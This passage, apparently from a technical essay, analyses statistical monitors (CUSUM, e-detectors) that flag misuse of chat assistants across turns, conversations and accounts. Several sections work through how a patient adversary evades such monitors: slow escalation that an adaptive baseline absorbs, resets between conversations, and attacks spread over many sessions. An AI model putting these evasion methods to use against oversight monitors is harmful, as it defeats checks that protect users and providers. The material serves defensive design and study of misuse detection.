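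Calibrating the threshold on real conversations doesn't remove this problem, because it limits only the average false-alarm rate across all users. If one user in a hundred resembles the novelist, that group's 9% rate adds 0.09 percentage points to the average. A provider could meet a 0.1% limit while nearly all its false alarms fell on this group, which could include role players like those whose conversations Corll's formula wrongly flagged.

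### Wording alone can change the flag rate

Punjabi's *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (2026) measured how five classifiers, including Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard, react to rewording. The audit started from 150 harmless prompts that look dangerous, taken from XSTest and a similar collection. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of harmless paraphrases.

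Punjabi then gave each prompt its own threshold, based on how the classifier scores paraphrases. False positives fell to between 11% and 23%. But the share of attacks caught in JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, also fell, from 36–100% to 10–42%, and four of the five classifiers caught only 10–14%. Those four caught no more attacks than random flagging at about the same rate would. Part of this loss may come from the method, because if a classifier gives every wording of a harmful request a high score, no single wording stands out from its paraphrases.

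These were single prompts chosen to be difficult, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary conversations, though the sensitivity to wording probably does. Someone who asks about one sensitive subject for ten turns could be well below the 14.6% break-even with one classifier and far above it with another.

### Planning for the most suspicious benign user

The simplest remedy, as with e-processes, is to replace the single benign rate with a range, such as "anything up to 20%", which statisticians call a *composite* hypothesis. In *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection*, Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn (2009) looked for the rule with the shortest worst-case delay among those that keep false alarms within the limit for every distribution in the range.

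Their solution is an ordinary CUSUM test designed for the *least favourable* pair of distributions, the benign and malicious distributions that are hardest to tell apart. For flags, these are the highest benign rate and the lowest malicious rate. The theorem requires independent observations. It also requires that no other benign distribution tend to give higher log-likelihood ratios than the benign one in the pair, and that no other malicious distribution tend to give lower ratios than the malicious one. Flag rates meet this second condition. *Non-Parametric Quickest Mean Change Detection* (2021) describes a version of the problem in which the distributions may also vary over time within known sets.

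If the benign rate may be as high as 20% and the malicious rate is 30%, a flag adds 0.41 and a quiet turn subtracts 0.13. The novelist's sum no longer tends to rise, but an attacker's sum rises by an average of only 0.028 per turn instead of 0.32. The table gives the approximate delay, ln γ / D, for an average run length of 10,000 turns.

| Highest benign flag rate covered | Delay if attackers draw flags on 30% of turns | Delay if attackers draw flags on 80% of turns |
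|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28 turns | 5 turns |
| 10% | 60 turns | 7 turns |
| 20% | 327 turns | 11 turns |

Protecting the novelist from false alarms makes the monitor useless with the weaker classifier and delays detection by about six turns with the stronger one. Even that delay is too long for most of the benchmark attacks.

A better algorithm can't avoid this delay. In *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, Ram and Ramdas (2026) prove a lower limit on the delay of any detector whose average run length is at least γ for every benign distribution in the range. As γ grows, the limit is about ln γ divided by the divergence between the malicious distribution and the nearest benign one. To lower this limit at the same γ, the provider has to narrow the benign range or find a signal that better separates malicious conversations from benign ones.

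Unnikrishnan and colleagues also considered a benign range in which a small share of the observations can come from any distribution. This range suits users who are ordinary apart from an occasional extreme score, because the least favourable pair then limits how far one observation can move the sum in either direction. In simulations with normally distributed data and an average run length of 1,000, allowing 5% of such outliers raised the delay from about 10 observations to 15, and allowing 0.5% raised it to 11.3. This would protect someone who pastes in one lurid page from a false alarm, but not a novelist whose messages are flagged all evening.

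### E-detectors

Robust CUSUM's theorem assumes that a user's turns are independent and that their distribution stays the same until the change. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) drops both assumptions for the false alarm guarantee. An *e-detector* is a nonnegative running measure of evidence whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of turns so far, for every benign distribution in the range. The corresponding limit for an e-process is always 1.

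If the monitor raises the alarm when the e-detector reaches γ, the average run length is at least γ for every benign user in the range. This is because the e-detector's average value at the alarm is at least γ and can't exceed the average number of turns until the alarm.

To build an e-detector, the monitor starts a new e-process at every turn and adds them together. For flags, this gives the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, with each likelihood ratio calculated from the highest benign rate in the range. In the 20% example, the ratio is 1.5 for a flag and 0.875 for a quiet turn. It averages exactly 1 for a user with a 20% flag rate and less than 1 for users with lower rates.

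The user may change topic at any time, provided that the chance of a flag, given the conversation so far, is at most 20% at every turn. An average of 20% isn't enough. Suppose the novelist spends two-thirds of the turns on plot, where 5% are flagged, and the rest on murder scenes, where 50% are flagged. The average is 20%, but the range of flag rates allowed for benign users has to extend to 50%. A classifier that flags only 30% of malicious turns then can't distinguish an attacker from a benign user, because 30% falls within that range.

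Shin and colleagues also give a version for risk scores between 0 and 1, which requires only that a benign user's average score stays at or below some value m. Each turn multiplies the evidence by

1 + λ(score/m − 1)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the bet. With m = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, a score of 0.8 multiplies the evidence by 2.5 and a score of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.75. The provider doesn't have to convert scores into likelihood ratios. For independent scores of this kind, Ram and Ramdas constructed a detector that reaches their lower limit on delay as γ grows.

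CUSUM also has an e-detector version. When benign behaviour is unstable, the provider has no model of it from which to calculate a tighter threshold for CUSUM, so both versions have to use γ. With the same threshold, the Shiryaev-Roberts version never raises the alarm later than the CUSUM version. Shin and colleagues compared the two on eight seasons of point margins from the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team that improved after LeBron James returned in 2014. The Shiryaev-Roberts version detected the improvement in March 2015, and the CUSUM version detected it in February 2016.

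In *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, Ramdas (2026) proves that e-detectors also limit early false alarms, which a long average run length alone does not. The probability of a false alarm by turn t is at most t/γ, where γ is the alarm threshold, so a threshold of 20,000 limits it to 0.1% over twenty turns. If the conversation's length isn't known in advance, the probability is at most the average length divided by γ. For a user whose conversations average ten turns, a threshold of 10,000 limits it to 0.1%, even if a few conversations run to hundreds of turns. This bound holds even if the user decides when to leave based on the conversation so far.

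### Separate baselines for topics and users

A provider can narrow the benign range by using a different expected flag rate for each topic. If genuine novelists are flagged on 20% of turns and attackers posing as novelists are flagged on 60%, the monitor gains 0.38 per turn during fiction, slightly more than the original classifier gained across all users. This benefit depends on the attackers' flag rate also rising during fiction. If it stays at 30%, the gain is again only 0.028 per turn. Attackers often use fiction as a pretext, so providers can't safely be lenient there.

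Setting a separate threshold for each topic also requires data from each topic. With E-valuator's method and a 0.1% limit on false alarms, twenty topics would require about 60,000 benign conversations, plus enough attacks on each topic to estimate the malicious rates.

Keeping a separate running sum for each topic also raises the threshold each sum must reach. *Who Drifted* describes a monitor that tracks the quality of a language model's answers with one e-process for each combination of topic and quality measure. Its main dataset had six topics and five measures, so each of the 30 e-processes needed a threshold 30 times as high to keep the overall false alarm rate the same. This adds 3.4 to the threshold on the logarithmic scale. The separation was still worthwhile because, at the same cost, the separate e-processes detected a mild decline in one topic that a monitor pooling the topics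 never detected.

A baseline for each user would address differences between people more directly, but estimating one takes a long history, which new accounts don't have. After 100 turns from someone with a true flag rate of 20%, the estimate has a standard error of four percentage points, so it could be 12% or 28%.

### When the benign state itself switches

The monitor can treat a change of topic as a second kind of change-point instead of choosing a baseline in advance. *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of a Nuisance Change* (Lau and Tay, 2019) developed this approach for machines. A motor bearing vibrates differently when the motor goes from idling to full load, and differently again when the bearing is damaged. The change in load is a *nuisance change*, which should not raise an alarm, and the damage is the *critical change*.

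In a conversation, a move from everyday questions to fiction would be the nuisance change and a move to misuse the critical one. At each turn, the test works like this:

1. For each recent turn at which misuse could have started, calculate how probable the later observations are if the user is malicious, once for everyday topics and once for fiction. Keep the higher value.
2. Calculate how probable the same observations are if the user is benign, allowing a switch to fiction at whichever turn fits best.
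3. Raise the alarm if the first probability is large enough relative to the second for any starting turn.

A burst of flags counts as evidence of misuse only to the extent that a change of topic can't explain it. A simpler scheme would first detect the change of topic and then switch to another baseline, but any mistake about the topic would carry over into the search for misuse. Lau and Tay's test did better than such a two-stage scheme in simulations.

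The speed of their test depends on the smallest of four divergences, one for each pairing of a malicious state with a benign one. Suppose benign flag rates are 5% for everyday topics and 20% for fiction, and malicious rates are 30% and 60%. The hardest pair to tell apart is an attacker on an everyday topic (30%) and a genuine novelist (20%). The divergence between them is 0.028, so the test is no faster than robust CUSUM in the worst case.

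Detection would be much faster if the monitor could also observe the topic. A topic classifier that was right 90% of the time, independently at each turn, would add 1.76 per turn to the evidence separating that pair. The smallest divergence would then be 0.32, the same as for the original classifier with a single benign rate. Most of the delay in this example therefore comes from not knowing the topic, which is usually easier to recognise than intent.

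Lau and Tay's model allows only one nuisance change, but people often go back and forth between subjects. A *hidden Markov model* can represent this. In such a model, an unobserved state, such as the topic, switches at random with fixed probabilities. Lau and Tay cite earlier work showing that CUSUM remains asymptotically optimal when behaviour before and after the change being detected follows hidden Markov models. The provider would have to estimate the switching probabilities as well as the flag rates.

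### A baseline that learns can absorb misuse

A monitor could also update a user's baseline after every turn, for example by moving it 5% of the way towards the latest result. The baseline would then adapt to someone who gradually takes up crime writing, but also, just as well, to gradual misuse.

Suppose a user's flag rate rises by a quarter of a percentage point per turn, from 5% to 55% over 200 turns, and the baseline never lags by more than about five points. If CUSUM is set to detect a rate 25 points above the baseline, its sum tends to rise only when the user's rate is at least roughly ten points above the baseline. This user's rate never gets that far above it, even though the classifier eventually flags more than half of their turns. Someone who knew how the baseline updates could avoid detection by escalating this slowly.

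The same thing can happen to a whole service. If the provider resets the alarm threshold every month so that 0.1% of recent conversations exceed it, the threshold rises as misuse becomes more common. To prevent this, the provider can limit how far a baseline may move, update it only from conversations that reviewers have checked, or run a second test against a fixed baseline.

### When the classifier changes

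The scores can also shift when users' behavior has not changed. *Who Drifted* measured this in language models that grade other models' answers. Replacing the grader with another model from the same family raised most average scores, by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Telling the original grader to be stricter lowered them by as much as 0.23. If an update to a misuse classifier raised the benign flag rate from 5% to 10%, CUSUM's average run length would fall from roughly 100,000 turns to about 1,200.

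The study's remedy is to have the current grader rescore a fixed set of 200 human-labeled items at regular intervals. Because the items and labels never change, only a change in the grader can alter its average disagreement with the labels. An e-process tests for such a change. It detected the replacement model in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on the other.

A chat provider could do the same by rescoring a fixed set of labelled conversations. If the scores shift, the classifier has changed. If the scores stay the same while flags in live traffic increase, the cause is the users or the chat model. The provider can't tell which from the fixed set, because it contains replies from the old chat model.

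On stable streams, the e-process stayed within its false alarm limit, while the significance test, repeated at the 5% level after every new score, raised false alarms on at least two-thirds of the streams. The e-process also needed no extra data for calibration, whereas Page-Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, had to be calibrated on 60 additional stable streams. On the first dataset, Page-Hinkley detected the replacement model in only 8% of runs.

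The e-process had an exact baseline because the researchers drew items at random from a fixed set and had already calculated the original grader's average on all of them. A provider monitoring conversations can only estimate how benign users behave, so the guarantee is no better than that estimate.

The streams were also far longer than conversations, with 1,200 items each, and the e-process typically took between 120 and 555 items to detect a change. In a five-turn conversation, it would almost never detect anything. Repeated checking would also cause fewer false alarms in a conversation that short, since five checks at the 5% level produce a false alarm in at most 25% of cases. The study's results therefore apply more readily to a provider's combined traffic, where thousands of scores may arrive every hour, than to a single conversation.

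## Can an adversary stay below the alarm threshold?

An adversary who knows about the monitor can behave so much like a benign user that evidence barely accumulates. No detector can rule this out, but the theory shows how much harm such an adversary can do before the alarm goes off, and which safeguards reduce that harm.

### When the adversary knows the false alarm limit

The classical formula for CUSUM's delay, ln γ / D, assumes that the attacker's behaviour stays fixed as the provider raises γ, the required average run length. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, instead study an adversary who knows γ and moves closer to normal behaviour as γ grows. They call the adversary *covert* if the detection delay is of order γ instead of ln γ. With γ at 10,000, the delay is thousands of turns instead of dozens. The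 alarm then comes about as late as a false alarm would have, so the monitor is almost useless.

The outcome depends on γD, the evidence that the adversary gives away during the average wait for a false alarm. In their 2026 paper, which replaces continuous time with separate turns, Ramtin and colleagues prove that the delay follows one of three patterns as the adversary's behaviour approaches normal:

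| What happens to γD as γ grows | Detection delay |
|---|---|
| It grows without limit | about ln(γD)/D |
| It settles at a fixed value | a fixed fraction of γ |
| It shrinks to zero | about γ |

The classical formula fails because it divides by D, which is shrinking, so the delay it gives can exceed γ. The optimal delay can't exceed γ, because a rule that ignores the text and always raises the alarm at turn γ has a delay of at most γ.

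These delays are for the best possible detector, a CUSUM tuned to the adversary's exact behavior. A monitor tuned to a bolder attacker does worse. With the 30% classifier, for example, its sum doesn't tend to rise for a user below the 14.6% break-even rate.

### How much harm can a patient adversary do?

Suppose a benign user's risk scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an adversary's scores have mean μ. The evidence per turn is μ²/2, and the classical delay is 2 ln γ / μ². With γ = 10,000, the delay is 18 turns for μ = 1, 74 for μ = 0.5 and 295 for μ = 0.25.

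If harm per turn is proportional to μ, an adversary does more total harm before detection by going slower. Halving μ halves the harm per turn but quadruples the detection delay, so the total doubles, from 18 units to 37 and, with a second halving, to 74. If harm per turn instead equals the evidence per turn, μ²/2, the longer delay offsets the lower harm per turn, and the total is ln γ, or 9.2, whatever the value of μ.

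Those totals use the classical formula, which overstates the delay for small μ. In continuous time there are exact formulas. The threshold h solves

(2/μ²)(e^h − h − 1) = γ

and the delay is (2/μ²)(e^−h + h − 1). The table treats each turn as one unit of time and uses the exact delays to calculate harm.

| Shift μ | Classical delay | Exact delay | Total harm if each turn does μ | Total harm if each turn does μ²/2 |
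|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 49 | 25 | 6.1 |
| 0.25 | 295 | 153 | 38 | 4.8 |
| 0.03 | 20,000 | 2,600 | 77 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 184,000 | 5,600 | 56 | 0.3 |

In the fourth column, a slower adversary still does more total harm, but the gain is smaller than the classical formula suggests, and the total peaks at about 77 units. An even slower adversary does less harm because an alarm that would have occurred without the attack ends it. In the last column, going slowly only reduces the total harm.

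The peak is about 0.77√γ, consistent with the proof by Ramtin and colleagues that the maximum damage is of order √γ. Their 2026 paper generalises this to harm that grows as D^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1. The maximum damage is then of order γ^(1−ρ), so the adversary gains less from patience as ρ approaches 1.

A strict false alarm limit can allow more harm than the classical delay suggests. Raising γ from 10,000 to a million lengthens that delay by only half for an attacker with fixed behaviour, but it multiplies the greatest possible harm by ten for a patient adversary whose harm grows with μ.

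### Which case describes misuse?

Misuse made up of ordinary-looking requests is closer to the first case. With the same 30% classifier and γ = 10,000, a user completes roughly 25 harmful turns before the alarm if every turn is harmful, 35 if half are, and 45 if a quarter are. The count rises because mixing in harmless turns reduces the evidence per turn more than it reduces the harm per turn.

The adversary's pace matters much less if the classifier almost never flags ordinary turns. Suppose it flags 80% of harmful turns and one benign turn in 10,000. A rule that raises the alarm at the second flag within a hundred turns would have an average run length of about a million turns. It would stop a user after about two and a half harmful turns on average, whether every turn was harmful or only one in ten.

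An attacker collecting instructions needs a certain total amount, so a slow pace may let them finish before the alarm. Suppose the goal takes 20 units and each turn supplies μ. At μ = 1, the attacker needs 20 turns and the alarm comes after 15 on average. At μ = 0.5, the attacker needs 40 turns and the alarm comes after 49 on average, so the attack will often succeed.

A monitor can move towards the second case by judging the information in the replies, since evidence of malicious intent then tends to arrive with the useful help. This works only if the monitor can recognise the help as harmful, and an answer about window locks looks the same whoever asks.

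### What the provider can change

The most dependable remedy is a classifier that responds more strongly to harm. If a new classifier's output shifts twice as much for the same amount of harm, the most harm an adversary can do while staying below the threshold halves. To get the same reduction from the old classifier, the operator would have to cut γ to a quarter, which would cause about four times as many false alarms.

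A second detector can help if it responds to different signs. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang, 2018) supplements a CUSUM-based monitor for power networks with a test that assumes no particular form of attack. But two detectors have to share the false alarm limit, and splitting it equally raises each log-likelihood threshold by 0.69.

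**Shorter conversations** give the monitor less evidence, but they also limit the harm an adversary can do. In a conversation of n turns, a monitor with a false alarm rate of 0.1% can catch the adversary in the normal example with a probability of at most Φ(μ√n − 3.09), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 20 turns, this limit is 92% at μ = 1, 20% at μ = 0.5 and 2% at μ = 0.25. An adversary who accepts a 50% risk of an alarm can do about 3.1√n units of harm, which is 14 units in 20 turns and 31 in 100.

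But a limit on conversation length makes the adversary harder to catch if the monitor resets when a new conversation starts. At a pace of 0.31 per turn, the best monitor has a 50% chance of catching the adversary in one conversation of 100 turns. If it checks twenty five-turn conversations separately, its chance of catching the adversary at least once is only 15%. It also wrongly flags 2% of benign users over the twenty conversations, instead of 0.1%. The attacker that Shen and colleagues tested against TurnGate benefited from a similar reset, since it could return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block.

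**Randomised thresholds** make it harder for an adversary to stop just short of the alarm. By Ville's inequality, the false alarm rate is at most the average of e^−h over the thresholds h the provider might draw. To keep that rate below 0.1%, the provider could use a threshold of 3.0 in 1% of conversations and about 7.6 in the rest, instead of 6.91 in all of them. An adversary who stayed between 3.0 and 7.6 would then have a 1% chance of triggering the alarm in each conversation, but in the other 99% of conversations adversaries would have slightly more room than before. Randomisation does little against the patient adversary in the theorems, who needs to know γ but not the threshold.

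Follow-up questions can draw out evidence that ordinary messages lack. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) reviews research on detectors that choose what to observe next. These detectors rate each possible action by the Kullback-Leibler divergence it would produce after a change. In the normal-distribution example, a question that raised the divergence from 0.125 to 0.5 at every turn would cut the delay from 49 turns to 15. But the adversary writes the answer, so a question such as "What do you need this for?" produces hardly any divergence if a false answer is easy to invent.

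Disguising the questions removes most of their benefit. *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (Lo and Bloch, 2026) studies a detector that learns nothing from passive observation and must hide its active probes from an adversary. The main part of its delay grows in proportion to ln(1/α), where α is the permitted probability of a false alarm, and probing doesn't reduce that part. The reduction in delay from probing grows only with the square root of ln(1/α), so when ln(1/α) quadruples, the delay roughly quadruples but the reduction only doubles. A chat provider can usually ask its questions openly, so this limit need not apply.

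### Adding up evidence over an account

The remaining option is to carry evidence from one conversation to the next. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested this on 336 simulated user histories. Their detector, Magnet, works like this:

1. Experts list the components that each known kind of attack requires.
2. After each session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and marks which components they contain.
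3. The detector adds these to the user's list and never removes any.
4. It flags the user when the list covers a large enough share of any one attack.

Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a detector that judged each session separately. About 95% of alarms were correct for both. A third detector, which picked out a user's 20 most suspicious messages and judged them together, caught 72.0%. Magnet caught only about five more attacks than this third detector, so most of its advantage over the per-session detector came from looking across sessions.

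If the provider keeps a permanent list of the attack components that have appeared in each user's sessions, an adversary can't hide an attack by adding harmless sessions, but benign users also accumulate components. Suppose an attack has five components, any three of them trigger an alarm, and each appears independently in 1% of a web developer's sessions. The chance of a false alarm is under 1% after ten sessions and 74% after a hundred. The provider could let old components expire, but then a patient adversary could avoid the alarm by spreading the attack over a longer period.

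Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, gave a classifier up to 30 of each simulated user's most suspicious prompts together. The probability of ranking a harmful user above a benign one rose from 71% to 86% with Llama-3-70B as the classifier, but only from 76% to 79% with a smaller, specially trained guard model. A large share of harmless prompts in an attacker's history still raised the false alarm rate considerably. This is partly because long histories accumulate false flags. A benign user with a 5% flag rate has about 20 flagged prompts after 400, enough to fill most of the list.

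Simple strike counts have the same problem. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) reports that, across 1.5 million user turns, at least one detector of abuse towards the AI fired in 6.82% of conversations. If a misuse classifier fired as often on benign users, and independently in each conversation, a three-strike rule would catch about 15% of them within twenty conversations. A strike rule therefore needs a far more precise classifier, or strikes that expire.

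### Watching millions of accounts

With an average run length of 300,000 turns, about 99% of benign users go a year without a false alarm, but a million accounts still produce about 10,000 false alarms. If the service also has 100 malicious accounts and the monitor catches them all, only about one alarm in 100 is correct.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that a longer average run length can't in general control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. If no account ever turns malicious, a monitor with a finite average run length will still eventually raise an alarm, which must be false. The worst-case false discovery rate is therefore 100%.

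An alternative is to limit the error rate divided by the expected monitoring time. A provider that wants a false discovery rate of at most 10% over an average of up to 365 days would set this ratio to 0.1/365. Each account gets its own e-detector, and the threshold falls when many accounts look suspicious at once. With a million accounts and one observation a day, a single suspicious account needs a log-evidence of 22.0 to trigger an alarm. If a hundred accounts look suspicious at once, each needs only 17.4. The 80% classifier takes about twelve days to reach the higher threshold and about nine to reach the lower one.

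Monitoring many accounts is a much bigger problem against a patient adversary. To keep the total number of false alarms the same with a million accounts as with one, the provider has to multiply each account's γ by a million. This adds 13.8 to ln γ, or about seven turns with the 80% classifier. But the most harm an adversary can do in the first case grows with √γ, so it increases by a factor of a thousand.

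### New accounts, shared accounts and privacy

A new account starts with no evidence against it, so account-level monitoring works only as well as the provider can link accounts to people. Isak and Dressman assume that an attacker uses one user ID, and leave linking accounts by payment details, devices or IP addresses to future work. Brown and colleagues point out that opening new accounts takes time and money, can look unusual, and would become harder if providers checked identities as banks do.

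Broader links create the opposite problem, because they can combine several people who share an address or an account. If one malicious user with a 30% flag rate shares an account equally with nine people at 5%, the combined rate is 7.5%, and the evidence per turn falls from 0.32 to about 0.006. Banning the account would also punish the other nine people.

Monitoring accounts also means keeping a record of suspicion about people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. The provider can limit what it stores, because CUSUM needs only its current sum and Magnet needs only a list of components. But without the conversations that led to an alarm, a reviewer can't check it and a user can't easily contest it.

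A false alarm may also reach other people. In July 2026, Moon reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* that OpenAI would notify parents with linked accounts when their children broke its rules on violence.

### What OpenAI discloses about account-level review

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) say that the company monitors use with privacy safeguards and clear review processes, and that people who break the rules may lose access. Two recent announcements show that evidence from one conversation can affect later ones. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will answer more cautiously about information that could be misused when a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports that users who seek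 sexualised material about children receive a warning and a 24-hour suspension, and that repeat offenders may be permanently removed.

OpenAI also made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for that number. Calculating a false alarm rate would require the number of benign accounts under review and the number wrongly referred. OpenAI plans to begin regular reports in early 2027.
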